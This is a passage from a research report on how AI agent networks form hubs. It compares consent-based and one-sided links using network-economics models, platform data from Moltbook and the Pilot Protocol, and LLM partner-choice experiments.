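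This is a fair challenge to the theory, but people in the experiment had almost no reason to accept a place at the edge of a star, and a good reason to keep adding links. With high costs and five people, an outer member of a star would earn 12.51 points a round in equilibrium, compared with 12.50 alone and 26.92 in the complete network. The experiment is weaker evidence about settings where the complete network isn't an option, for instance because links keep lapsing.

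Participants also showed some of the behavior that could help produce a self-made hub. The odds that a participant offered someone a link rose by about 8% for each extra unit of effort that person had made in the previous round. The odds were nearly three times as high if the participant had offered the same link in the previous round. People responded to their partners' effort by working harder, as the model predicts, and in four of the five treatments they worked harder than was best for them given their links. In groups of nine, this behavior was accompanied by unequal numbers of partners, but not by a single hub.

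### Inferring capability from position

Even the least capable agent can be the hub. Suppose nine agents have an ability of 1 and a tenth has an ability of 0.85, with α = 0.05 and c = 0.0575. If they start without links, none form, because the best link is worth only 0.05, which is less than c.

Suppose the weakest agent's owner pays for extra compute during a product launch, which raises its level to 1.16 for a while. A link with it is then worth 0.058 to each side, so all nine other agents link to it. With nine partners, its best level is 1.33, so it stays highly active after the launch budget runs out. The other nine each have a level of 1.07, so links among them would be worth slightly less than they cost. The hub earns 0.367 with its links and would earn 0.361 without them, so it keeps them even if it can drop them all at once.

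The weakest agent now has the most links and the highest level, and the rank correlation between degree and capability is −1. The example relies on agents judging links at their current levels. If two of the others realized that a link would lead both to do more, they would form it. The example also relies on the difference in ability being small, because a much weaker agent would gain too little from nine links to justify them.

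In principle, one can correct for an agent's position by subtracting α times its partners' total level from its own level, which leaves its ability. In the four-agent star, this gives 1.82 − 0.2 × 4.09 = 1 for the hub and 1.36 − 0.2 × 1.82 = 1 for the others. But the correction requires a good estimate of α. Someone who thought α was 0.1 would get 1.41 for the hub and 1.18 for the others, and wrongly conclude that the hub was more capable. It is safer to test each agent on tasks for which it gets no help from its partners.

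Some other models tie an agent's position in the network more closely to its characteristics. In *Local Public Goods with Weighted Link Formation* (Kinateder and Merlino, 2022), agents differ from the start and choose how strong each link is as well as whether to form it. We may therefore learn more about an agent from records of how much work passes along each link than from a count of its partners.

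Researchers can also rerun the formation of a network of software agents many times, starting with the same unlinked agents and varying which one chooses first. If a different agent becomes the hub each time, its position is mostly luck. If the same agent always does, something about it matters, though that could be its name or the wording of its description rather than its capability.

### When agents learn from their work

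So far, each agent's ability has been treated as fixed. But an agent may improve with the work it gets, for example if it keeps notes on past jobs or its owner trains it on data from those jobs. A hub gets more work, so it may become the most capable agent even if it wasn't at first.

In the four-agent star at c = 0.4, the hub would initially be better off without links. If it stays long enough for learning to raise its ability from 1 to 1.1, while the others learn nothing, it earns 0.67 with its links and would earn 0.61 without them, so it has a reason to stay. The outer agents still don't find it worthwhile to link to each other, so the hub is now stable.

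If the outer agents learn too, an improvement of just 4% in all four agents makes links between the outer agents worthwhile, and the star becomes a complete network. The network's shape therefore depends on which agents learn from a job. An outer agent that only passes requests to the hub may learn little, but it could catch up if it received the hub's reasoning along with its answers.

Once a hub has learned from its work, it will score as the most capable agent even when each agent is tested alone. The score will be correct, but it won't show that the agent became a hub because it was more capable. Establishing that would require testing the agents before they form any links and again afterward.

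## Mutual consent compared with one-sided links

So far in this report, nearly every link has needed both agents' agreement. But an agent can also read another agent's posts, copy its published results or call its public service without asking. In *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation*, Bala and Goyal (2000) study links that one agent creates alone, using only its own resources. The other agent may benefit too, but its consent isn't needed.

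One-sided link formation removes the difficulty that led economists to pairwise stability. If two agents would each gain from a link even after bearing its cost, either can create it, so a Nash equilibrium can't leave them unlinked. They may still disagree about who should bear the cost, since each would prefer the other to do so.

### What a veto changes

The recipient of a link can veto it and bears a cost for it in Jackson and Wolinsky's model, but does neither in Bala and Goyal's. The five-agent star from the connections model can show whether the veto or the cost matters. In that star, δ is 0.5 and each outer agent bears a cost of 0.6 for its link to the hub.

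| | Hub can refuse links | Hub can't refuse links |
|---|---|---|
| Links cost the hub nothing | Star lasts, and the hub gets 2 | Star lasts, and the hub gets 2 |
| Links cost the hub 0.6 each | Hub cuts every link and gets 0 | Star lasts, and the hub gets −0.4 |

The hub's veto matters only in the bottom row, because a hub that pays nothing for its links has no reason to refuse any. At a cost of 0.6, the star has the highest total payoff, so removing the hub's veto helps the group at the hub's expense.

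Among AI agents, the resources a hub uses for each link depend on what the link is for. An agent that publishes a file uses almost no extra resources when another thousand agents download it, but an agent that answers questions uses compute on every question.

Among the six agents with capabilities from 1 to 6, the power to veto links affects who becomes a hub. If mutual consent isn't required, a link forms whenever at least one of the two agents wants it.

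| Value of a link to each agent | Links with consent | Links without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the two levels, minus 17 | 6–5, 6–4, 6–3 and 5–4 | The same four |
| Partner's level, minus 0.55 times own level | Six, in overlapping cliques | All fifteen |
| As in the second row, but creating a link also costs 4 | None | 6–1, 6–2, 6–3 and 5–1 |

In the first row, both agents value the link equally, so neither refuses a link that the other wants. In the second, a weaker agent always gains from linking to a stronger one, and the strongest agent can't refuse the others' links. Agent 6's payoff falls from 2.4 to −1.5. In the third, only the three weakest agents find a link worth creating, and agent 6 becomes a hub linked to them.

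If the value of a link depends only on the two agents it connects, requiring mutual consent changes the network exactly when one agent wants a link that would leave the other worse off. This requirement can turn a network with a capable hub into a sorted network or an empty one, but it has no effect on hubs that benefit from all their links.

An agent that can't refuse links may still ignore the requests that come through them. It would then look like a hub to anyone counting links, even though its partners get little from it.

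One-sided links don't always produce hubs. Bala and Goyal show that if benefits flow only to the agent that forms the link, and don't weaken with distance, the only networks that are stable in their strict sense are the empty network and the wheel. In a wheel, each agent forms one link and receives one. With five agents, each reaches the other four by forming a single link, and all have the same number of links.

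### The law of the few

In *The Law of the Few* (Galeotti and Goyal, 2010), agents choose how much information to gather themselves and which other agents to get it from. A few agents gather the information and the rest link to them.

Suppose each agent needs one unit of information, gathering a unit costs 10, and a link costs its creator 4. If one agent gathers the unit, everyone else can link to it for 4 instead of spending 10. Two hubs can also gather half a unit each, and a link to either is still worthwhile because gathering half a unit would cost 5. With three hubs, each would gather a third of a unit. Gathering that much costs only 3.33, so no agent would create a link for 4. The network therefore has at most two hubs, regardless of how many agents it has.

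The other agents gather no information, so the hubs get nothing from them. If answering them were any burden to a hub, it would refuse them if it could. Suppose instead that both sides must agree to a link and each has a linking cost of 4. An agent then accepts only partners that gather at least 0.4 units. Two agents might gather half a unit each and share it, but an agent that gathered nothing could not link to a hub.

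These are much the same incentives that led to sorting earlier, but without mutual consent the agents that gather the most become hubs.

With one-sided links, the most capable gatherer can become the hub even if it is only barely better than the rest. Suppose agent B is the only hub, and agent A gathers information with slightly less effort and so wants 1.1 units instead of 1. A links to B and gathers the extra 0.1 itself. If information flows both ways, B gets 0.1 from A and cuts its own gathering to 0.9. A makes up the difference, B cuts back again, and this continues until B gathers too little to be worth a link.

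*Core and Periphery in Networks* (Hojman and Szeidl, 2008) models agents that choose only their links. Benefits weaken with distance, and each further connection adds less than the last. The unique equilibrium is a star in which the center pays for no links, everyone else pays for one, and the center earns the most. In Hiller's model, where links need consent and both sides pay, the hub can earn less than its partners. Hojman and Szeidl also find a star when agents can bargain and pay each other, provided that a link creates more value for agents with more connections.

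### Agents that want to be central

Agents may also want a central position for its own sake, for instance because work reaches them through their partners' partners. Arieli, Correia-da-Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Centrality and the Emergence of Core-Periphery Networks*, give agent i the payoff

uᵢ = Σ aₖ × (number of walks of length k from i) − c × (number of links i pays for).

A walk follows links from agent to agent and may visit the same agent more than once. The weights aₖ are positive and never increase with walk length, so short walks count at least as much as long ones.

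Arieli and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium has a core whose members are linked to everyone, and no other links. The core can have any number of agents, from none to all. This pattern is stricter than a nested network because it has only two tiers.

The proof relies on imitation. Suppose agent j pays for a link to k, while agent i has no link to k. If linking to k would make i at least as well connected as j, then i would gain more from the link than j does. Since j finds the link worth its cost, i would too.

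Unless the network is complete, there is some agent that no other agent has initiated a link to. The partners this agent has chosen form the core. By imitation, every other agent must also be linked to all of them. There can't be any links outside the core, because the first agent would gain by copying those too. The proof does not consider whether the recipient wants the link.

The theorem does not determine how concentrated the network will be. Suppose there are ten agents and a walk of length k has weight 0.05ᵏ. At a linking cost of 0.07, the formulas given by Arieli and colleagues allow five equilibria: the empty network, the complete network, and networks with a core of one, two or three agents. In the star, which has a core of one, the hub gets 0.483 and each outer agent gets 0.004.

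This result, too, depends on links having no cost for the hub. The hub's last link is worth about 0.055 to it. If each link also cost the hub 0.07 and the hub could refuse links, it would start cutting them and the star would break up.

How agents measure centrality also matters. Arieli and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 model in which agents maximize PageRank, a score that divides each agent's influence among the agents it links to. This makes a link from a hub with many outgoing links worth less, and the network tends to break into small cycles and separate groups.

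### Preferential attachment

Hubs can also form without consent, payoffs or capability. In preferential attachment, agents join one at a time. Each newcomer creates a fixed number of links, and its chance of linking to an existing agent is proportional to the number of links that agent already has.

If each newcomer creates m links, the i-th agent to join has on average about m√(t/i) links once there are t agents. With m = 3 and 10,000 agents, the 100th to join has about 30 links, the 2,500th has 6 and the newest has 3. Only about 1% of agents have 30 or more links, and these hubs are the oldest agents.

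In preferential attachment, agents with more links are more likely to gain new ones. A variant multiplies each agent's chance of gaining a link by a fixed quality score, so a capable latecomer can overtake older agents. Telling whether an agent became a hub because of its existing links or its quality requires records of when each link formed and an independent measure of quality.

Requiring consent would limit this process only if agents refused some requests. If they accepted every request, the network would look the same as one without consent. If every agent refused new partners once it had 20, no hub could have more than 20 links, and newcomers would have to look elsewhere.

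### Moltbook, where attention needs no consent

Moltbook is a forum, similar to Reddit, on which AI agents post, comment and vote. It launched in late January 2026. An agent doesn't need permission to comment on a post or upvote it, so the links that researchers draw from this activity are one-sided.

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) analyzed twelve days of activity by 15,083 accounts. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covered the first three and a half days, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) used everything Hou and Ji could retrieve on February 2. All three papers found high concentration, but the degree depends on the measure.

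| Measure | Concentration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes received | Top 1% of accounts have 97%; Gini 0.992 | Price and colleagues |
| Comments written | Gini 0.926 | Price and colleagues |
| Posts written | Gini 0.601 | Price and colleagues |
| Posts and comments written | Gini 0.839 | Holtz |
| Incoming interactions | Top 10% of agents have nearly half | Hou and Ji |

The upvote figures are the most extreme and probably the least reliable. One post received 886,840 upvotes, almost 60 times the number of active accounts in the study. Many more accounts had registered, but it seems doubtful that each vote came from an independent agent. Without the top 1% of accounts, the Gini coefficient for upvotes falls to 0.786. Incoming comments and replies are closer to links as the theory defines them, and they are much less concentrated.

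Agents rarely returned attention. Price and colleagues found that only 1.0% of links from a commenter to an author were reciprocated, while Holtz found 19.7%. A difference in method could explain much of this gap. Price and colleagues counted only comments made directly on posts, up to 100 per post, so an author's reply to a commenter in the same thread would count as returning attention in Holtz's data but not in theirs. Even Holtz's figure is below the 30% to 70% he cites for some human social networks.

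Counting only the pairs in which attention went both ways gives a rough idea of what would remain if links had to be mutual. Holtz's network has 6,899 such pairs, or 2.3 partners per agent. The network of Price and colleagues has about 550 among 14,067 agents. However, an agent that doesn't reply may never have seen the comment, so the lack of a reply doesn't necessarily mean that the agent would refuse a link.

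The first quarter of accounts to post received 1,692 upvotes on average, and the last quarter received 1.9. The medians were 21 and 1. This fits preferential attachment, but Price and colleagues point out that early accounts also had more time to collect votes, faced less competition, and may have had more skilled operators.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, disagree that Moltbook has lasting leaders. They calculated every agent's PageRank for each day. The top agents' share fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low, and the leading agents changed from day to day. They also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen got comments, and only one got valid recommendations.

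Both findings can be true, because attention can be very unequal at any given time without going to the same agents each day. Price and colleagues also observed a median of only two and a half minutes between an account's first and last action. The theory of stable networks is about ongoing relationships, and Moltbook seems to have had few.

Data from later months confirm the inequality but do not establish its cause. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) covers 174,458 agents from January to March. The Gini coefficient for agents' connections was 0.863 overall and above 0.59 in each of eight weeks. Two-thirds of the agents showed at least one sign of coordinated activity, such as duplicate content or synchronized posting. Removing them lowered the coefficient only to 0.781.

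A sample from Reddit had a coefficient of 0.205 on the same measure. Commenting on Reddit doesn't require the author's consent either, so one-sided links can't fully explain Moltbook's hubs.

*Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the median agent made four posts or comments, while the two most active made more than 940,000 each. When links are one-sided, an agent that comments on everything soon has links to everyone, however capable it is.

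The results also depend on how researchers build the network. *MoltGraph* (2026) finds that the top 1% of agents account for 29% of engagement over 30 days, and describes dense local groups that are almost all connected. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) also finds a few hubs, but reports low clustering and several isolated groups.

### The Pilot Protocol, where both agents agree

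On the Pilot Protocol, a link requires a completed handshake between two agents. Calin took a snapshot of the network on February 11, 2026, when it had 626 agents and 1,567 links.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Average number of links per agent | 5.0 |
| Most links held by one agent | 39 |
| Agents with no links to others | 66 |
| Agents in the largest connected group | 412 |
| Average clustering coefficient | 0.373 |

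The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of an agent's partners that are linked to each other. In a random network of the same size and density, it would be about 0.008. In a star network it would be zero, so the Pilot network isn't simply a set of hubs with separate followers. Its degree centralization, the measure from the start of the report, is only about 0.05.

Calin considers the distribution of links consistent with preferential attachment but notes that the network is too small to be sure. Other features of the network fit less well, because simple preferential attachment with an average of five links per agent would give the oldest agent about 63 links, leave no agent without links, and produce little clustering.

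Preferential attachment would also make the oldest agents the hubs. The registry assigns addresses in order, so an agent's address shows roughly when it joined. Converted to ordinary numbers, the addresses of the ten best-connected agents are 763, 783, 800, 859, 861, 917, 987, 999, 1000 and 1001. None is among the first 700. Preferential attachment could still explain this if most of the earlier agents had left by February, but the snapshot doesn't include past members, so it can't be used to check.

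Three of the ten hubs, including the one with 39 links, registered one after another. This would be a strange coincidence if hubs owed their position to capability, so it seems more likely that someone set them up together or that agents that joined at about the same time linked to each other. Calin found many links between agents with adjacent or nearly adjacent addresses, and mentioned that some agents were test deployments that can't be told apart from the rest in the data.

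Links between neighbors in the registration order could also explain the clustering. If every agent linked to the two that registered just before it and the two that registered just after, the clustering coefficient would be 0.5, even if capability had no effect on which agents linked.

### How much choice the agents had

It isn't clear how often Pilot's agents used their veto. Under Teodor's specification, a link forms automatically when two agents each request one with the other, so two agents that ran the same setup script, one that listed them both, would link without either judging the other. Calin suggests that such scripts may explain why 64% of agents had set up a link to themselves.

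Pilot Protocol's *How Hundreds of Agents Autonomously Adopted Pilot* gives a different explanation, that the agents linked to themselves to test their connections. It reports that agents wrote their own reasons for each request and chose partners for their skills. But they all learned about the network from the same instruction file, and Teodor, in *626 AI Agents Built a Social Network. No Human Told Them To*, says every agent joined through the same steps. Their choices may have been much less independent than the number of agents suggests.

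The published accounts also differ. Pilot Protocol gives a clustering coefficient of 0.47 and describes groups of agents for machine learning, research and infrastructure. Calin's paper gives 0.373, and the largest groups it describes include wellness and career advice. Teodor and Calin are the same person, and his company, Vulture Labs, built and runs the network, so none of these accounts is independent.

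The data also contain no measure of capability. Agents describe their own skills with tags that nobody checks, and 42% of agents, including the best-connected one, have no tags. Calin didn't test whether agents with similar tags tend to link to each other, and even that test would show only whether linked agents do similar work. Moltbook's data don't measure capability either, because upvotes and comments measure popularity. Both networks therefore offer evidence about concentration, but not about whether the most capable agents become hubs.

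Concentration appears to be lower on Pilot than on Moltbook. Pilot's best-connected agent has about six times the average number of links, according to the registry's counts. On Moltbook, the author with the most commenters received comments from 423 accounts, about 55 times the average in Price and colleagues' data.

Hubs turning partners away could explain this, but so could other differences between the networks. The Moltbook network is more than 20 times as large, which leaves room for bigger hubs, and posting a comment commits an agent to much less than a standing link does. Isolating the effect of consent would require running the same agents on the same platform with and without a veto.

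Pilot says it has since grown to roughly 250,000 agents. The figure appears in a company announcement on 01net, *Pilot Protocol Launches with $4.5M to Build the Internet for Agents*, and The Next Web repeats it. Neither article gives any data on links.

Registration counts can be misleading. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) finds that only 3% to 15% of agents registered under the ERC-8004 standard, depending on the blockchain, have a valid file listing at least one service. Ownership is also concentrated, with Gini coefficients above 0.7 on two blockchains. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counts 386,665 registered identities across 26 blockchains, but only 20,922 that publish services through MCP, a standard for connecting agents to tools.

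A record of refused handshakes would be more informative than another count of agents. Pilot's specification describes a log of when agents create and revoke trust, which could show whether hubs have more links because they are older or because they lose fewer. But the specification doesn't list refusals among the logged events. Without them, one can't tell whether an agent has no links because no other agent wanted it as a partner or because it turned them all down.

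## How language-model agents choose partners in experiments

In a laboratory, unlike in the live networks, researchers can choose how capable each agent is and record every refusal. Most experiments address only one or two of the theory's four premises: links require mutual consent, agents rank potential partners the same way, capable agents are more desirable, and capable agents are no less willing to link.

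### Do agents prefer more capable partners?

In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) let networks of language-model agents grow over 100 steps. Each network had two types of agent, such as a stronger (newer or larger) model and a weaker one. It began with four unlinked agents, two of each type. A new agent joined in about half the steps, so a run with the published settings ends with about 54 agents.

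The agents had to answer questions whose evidence came in five snippets, and each agent held only one. In every step, the software picked three pairs of agents. One agent in each pair, the sender, wrote a paragraph to persuade the other to work with it. The receiver either rejected the offer or accepted it and chose the strength of the link, meaning its message length, rounds of conversation and reasoning effort.

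Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured each type's influence by dividing the total strength of its outgoing links by that of its incoming links. A type with a ratio above 1 gets more attention from others than it gives them.

Researchers compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and Llama 3.3 70B with Llama 3.1 8B. The stronger model usually had more influence, though the size of the difference varied with the task and the pair. Proprietary models also generally had more influence than open ones in comparisons of GPT with Llama, Gemini with Qwen, and Grok with Mistral.

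An agent's role could affect its centrality more than its model did, though. In one set of runs, every agent used Gemini 3.5 Flash, but half were told to explain and half to verify. The Explainers became more central. Proponents likewise became more central than Opponents in debates, and analysts told to be comprehensive became more central than those told to be selective. Zhang and Krishnamurthy then gave the favored roles to the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the others to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents using the weaker model still usually became more central. They call this a glass-ceiling effect because it keeps capable agents out of central positions.

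The receivers' instructions may explain both results. Receivers saw the sender's role and model name, and had instructions to judge reliability by how persuasive, representative and confident the pitch was. A receiver could favor GPT-4.1 because it recognized the name, and a Proponent may write a more persuasive pitch than an Opponent. Zhang and Krishnamurthy say they balanced the two types to be about equally correct at the start, so the extra attention may not have reflected better answers. The experiment is decent evidence that agents prefer partners that look capable, but weaker evidence that they can identify which partners are capable.

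### How much of the pattern the software creates

The software that picked the pairs favored types that were already prominent. The chance that a sender came from type R was

(S_R + 1.5 × N_R) / (S + 1.5 × N),

where S_R is the total strength of that type's outgoing links, N_R is its number of agents, and S and N are the same totals for the whole network. Suppose that after 100 steps R has half of the 54 agents and 60% of the total strength, which is 300. The software then picks a sender from R 58% of the time. A similar rule based on incoming links picked the receivers.

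Part of the reinforcement therefore comes from the rule itself, because a type that has received attention gets to make more pitches. The rule treats both types alike, so the receivers' choices or the senders' pitches must explain why the stronger model or the Explainers kept winning. But the rule does affect the size of the gap, and a run in which every agent had an equal chance to pitch would show by how much.

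The rule also selects a type and then picks an agent of that type at random, so a popular agent gets no more exposure than an unpopular one of the same type. Zhang and Krishnamurthy find a few highly connected agents and contrast this with a random graph. This is a weak baseline, because the oldest agents in a growing network have had the most chances to link.

They prove that if the software's choices respond weakly enough to past prominence, each type's share of the communication settles at a single value, so which type becomes central doesn't depend on early luck, unlike in the models of identical agents. Their formula predicted the course of the simulated networks with an average error of 10% to 11%.

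### What central agents pass on

Central agents spread their mistakes, so it matters which agents become central. Zhang and Krishnamurthy fixed the links in networks that had already formed, then let the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. When the central agents were reliable, the share of agents with correct answers rose and the share repeating false claims fell. When they were unreliable, the opposite happened. False claims that started at the edge of the network often stayed there.

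The researchers also tried weakening the favored role's advantage. While the network formed, they subtracted a fixed amount from the strength of every link from, say, an Explainer to a Verifier. The agents' answers improved modestly when the favored role was the less reliable one, but gradually got worse when it was the more reliable one.

Every agent in these two tests ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results apply directly to central agents that are right or wrong, but only indirectly to central agents that run on a better or worse model. They suggest that an operator should check whether hubs are any good before breaking them up.

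### Do agents agree on who is the better partner?

How much agents agree seems to depend on what they know about each other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million decisions from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout. In each decision, a newcomer to a social network saw a random sample of 10 or 50 members and had to link to a fixed number of them, between two and five, without needing their consent.

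When the newcomer knew only how many links each member had, all four models tended to pick the members with the most links. The resulting networks of 1,500 agents looked much like those produced by a rule that always picks the candidates with the most links, which is more extreme than preferential attachment. Agents that follow this rule agree almost completely on whom to pick. The models had no other information to choose by, so this doesn't show that they would put popularity ahead of anything else.

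Newcomers no longer agreed on how to rank candidates when members also had a personal attribute. In networks of 350 agents, the models mostly linked newcomers to members who shared their attribute, most strongly for political orientation. A liberal newcomer and a conservative one therefore ranked the same candidates differently. GPT-4o Mini linked almost exclusively within groups for nearly every attribute.

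Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics among Multi-LLMs*, measured how agents weigh a candidate's popularity, its similarity to them, and the contacts they share against each other. They placed agents in real networks of college friends, phone users and employees, and had them choose from 5 or 15 candidates. The table shows how much the odds that an agent picks a candidate are multiplied when the candidate scores one standard deviation higher on one of these measures. A value below 1 means a higher score makes the agent less likely to pick the candidate.

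| Network | Model | Popularity | Similarity | Shared contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends at Caltech | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ×1.6 | ×1.7 | ×1.7 |
| Friends at Caltech | Llama 3 70B | ×1.3 | ×11 | ×2.3 |
| Phone users in Andorra | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ×1.7 | ×7.0 | ×0.9 |
| Phone users in Andorra | Llama 3 70B | ×1.5 | ×50 | ×1.0 |
| Employees of a company | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ×2.0 | ×0.09 | ×3.1 |
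| Employees of a company | Llama 3 70B | ×2.8 | ×0.7 | ×2.0 |

Similarity usually mattered most among friends and phone users. In the company, it made a candidate less likely to be chosen, because ordinary employees wanted links with managers. Popular candidates had an advantage in all three settings.

Popularity had a stronger effect for all four models tested when a recommendation system, rather than random sampling, produced the list of candidates in the company network. For GPT-4o Mini, the odds multiplier rose from 4 to 24. A directory that recommends agents could strengthen hubs in the same way, whatever the agents prefer.

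Papachristou and Yuan also gave the same choices to about 200 people. The three considerations had the same order of importance for people and models, but each model's choices were much more consistent than people's. This fits the crowding onto a single carrier reported in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*. If many agents run on a few models, they may agree on a ranking more than people would, even if the ranking is wrong.

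Newer models also had stronger preferences. In growing networks of 200 agents, GPT-3.5 favored well-connected agents, while GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 favored the best-connected agent so strongly that the networks resembled stars. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

In *Not Birds of a Feather*, Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a task and had it choose one of six candidate partners, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The instructions said the candidates were identical in capability, tools, knowledge, speed and cost, and differed only in personality. In 150 trials, the agent chose the conscientious candidate 69% of the time, the open-minded one 22% and the anxious, vigilant one 9%. It never chose the outgoing, agreeable or balanced candidates.

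The agents chose the open-minded candidate in every trial that called for creative ideas, and the conscientious one in 97% of those that called for a plan. They apparently treated personality as a sign of skill, despite the instructions. This resembles the earlier case of the coder and the translator.

In another 225 trials, the choosing agent also had a personality. It picked a partner like itself 11% of the time, less than the 17% expected by chance. Conscientious agents picked the conscientious candidate in 29% of trials, compared with 69% for agents without a personality, and often preferred a vigilant or open-minded one. So two agents with the same task can prefer different partners because their own personalities differ.

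The setting may explain why Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found a strong preference for similar partners and Wang and colleagues found none. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert asked models to join a social network, while Wang and colleagues asked them to staff a project. Markets for agents' services are more like staffing a project. Agents in these markets would probably agree on how to rank partners for any one kind of work, but not on a single ranking for all work.

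### Do capable agents accept weaker ones?

When an agent must pick three of 50 candidates, its choices show which ones it prefers, but not whether it would reject the others if it had room for them. Capable agents become hubs if they accept less capable partners, while the network sorts by capability if they reject them.

Papachristou and Yuan came close to testing this. In a check on one of their experiments, the chosen agent had to confirm the link, and it always did. But the agents differed only in traits such as hobbies and favorite colors, and a link didn't take anything away from them, so the theory also predicts that no agent would refuse.

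Education is the closest proxy for capability in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's data. Newcomers without a college degree linked to graduates more often than graduates linked to people without one, and graduates were more inclined to choose each other. Groups that attracted more links from outside ended up with more links on average. Everyone had to accept the links they were offered, so the data can't show whether graduates' preference for each other would have led to sorting instead if they could have refused.

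Receivers in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's experiment could refuse, but the influence ratio doesn't show whether they did. Suppose a newcomer pitches to one strong agent and two weak ones. The strong agent grants a link of strength 1 and the weak ones grant 2 each. The software rescales each step's links so that their strengths add up to 1, so the strong agent's incoming link becomes 0.2. If all three had granted the same strength, it would have been 0.33. The strong agent's outgoing links are the same either way, so granting less raises its ratio.

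A strong model can therefore score highly because others want to hear from it, because it gives others little attention, or both. The ratio doesn't show whether an agent accepts everyone or is selective. Zhang and Krishnamurthy estimated how much attention each type gives the other to predict how the network grows, and they released their code and data. Someone could use these to check whether the stronger models were more selective.

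*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* measures capability more carefully, scoring six agents on mathematics, facts and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. In each of 2,400 episodes, the agents divided into teams to answer a question. One agent could change teams per round, for up to 30 rounds, and the teams counted as stable if no agent would choose to move.

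| How the agents decided | Stable outcomes | Same answer when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Random teams | 28% | – |
| Direct question | 42% | 64% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58% | 74% |
| Majority of several reasoned answers | 63% | 79% |
| Guided comparison of skills and coordination costs | 73% | 86% |

Teams settled more often when their agents were more consistent. Consistency matters to the theory because its prediction of a stable network is useful only if agents stop changing their choices.

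The study is less informative about whether strong agents accept weak ones, because an agent could join any team and its members couldn't refuse. The paper's formula for a team's value also implies that no agent should have joined one. The formula averages the team's best scores in the three subjects, subtracts 0.15k^1.3 for a team of k agents, and divides the result equally. It gives each agent between 0.51 and 0.57 alone but at most 0.19 in a pair.

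The researchers counted an episode as stable if the agents, when asked, said they didn't want to move. In one stable episode, a GPT-4 agent joined two others because their skills complemented its own, though by the formula the agent's share fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The formula may overstate the drawbacks of coordination, since teams drawn from all three models answered more questions correctly than teams drawn from only one. If it doesn't, the agents were far too willing to team up.

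Strong models had a reason to be selective in the maze experiments, but Davidson and colleagues assigned the pairs, so no model could refuse a partner.

### When both sides have a say

Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, gave agents the most freedom. Fifty agents with different personas and lasting memories could post publicly, send private messages, join group chats and ignore anyone who wrote to them. They had no task and no list of candidate partners. The researchers ran the simulation ten times from the same starting point.

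In every run, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Each hour, 57% of pairs that had recently begun talking fell silent, and about 4% became lasting pairs, meaning they had been in contact for seven hours in a row. Some pairs formed in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. This suggests that which agents pair up is partly predictable, although the result passed the stricter of two tests only with the main choice of model and personas.

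Similarity in personality mostly failed to predict which pairs would last. Emotional tone in the first two hours was a somewhat better predictor. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in that period were 1.24 times as likely as average to become lasting pairs. These agents had nothing to gain from a capable partner, so the experiment provides no evidence about capable hubs. But it shows that mutual attention among language models can narrow to pairs even when nothing limits the number of partners.

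Other experiments require consent but rule out hubs by design. In *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026), 50 agents on each side of a market propose to and evaluate one another, but each can end up with only one partner. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studies agents that report their preferences to a central system, which assigns the matches. It finds that systems in which agents do best by reporting honestly work even better with language models than with people. That is encouraging for using a registry to assign partners, but it doesn't show what links agents would form by themselves.

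The table compares the main experiments on the two features that a full test would need.

| Experiment | Differences in capability | Who decides on a link |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Krishnamurthy | Yes, inferred from the model's size or version | The receiver |
| Papachristou and Yuan | No | The agent that chooses; both in one check |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | No | The newcomer |
| Wang and colleagues | No, declared equal | The agent with the task |
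| *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* | Yes, measured | The agent that moves |
| Alisch and colleagues | No | Both, by continuing to reply |

None of these experiments both measures agents' capability and has them form standing links that need both sides' consent. The Diagon market described earlier comes closest, but its trades weren't standing links.

### An experiment that would test the theory

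A suitable experiment could use groups of six agents, each on a different model. The researchers would first test each agent alone and rank the six. The agents would see the test results but not the model names, since *You're Hired* (2026) finds that observed capability is a better basis for choosing collaborators than a model's description. Each agent would see the other five in every round, so that the software didn't favor any agent.

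The experiment could run for 30 rounds, like Horvath's with people. In each round, agents could propose links, answer proposals and drop as many links as they liked. There would be four versions, combining two payoff rules with two consent rules, one requiring both agents to agree to a link and the other requiring only one. Under the first payoff rule, each agent in a link earns the product of their two levels, minus 17. Under the second, each earns its partner's level minus 0.55 times its own. As in the earlier six-agent examples, the first payoff rule should make agent 6 the best connected under either consent rule. The second should lead to overlapping cliques if both agents must agree, and to all 15 possible links if one is enough.

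Refusals would be the most informative data. The researchers could compare how often agents 6 and 4 accept a proposal from agent 2. Under the first payoff rule, agent 6 should accept at least as often as agent 4, and under the second it should accept less often. The agents would probably make the most mistakes when little is at stake, such as the 0.3 points agent 6 would lose by linking with agent 3.

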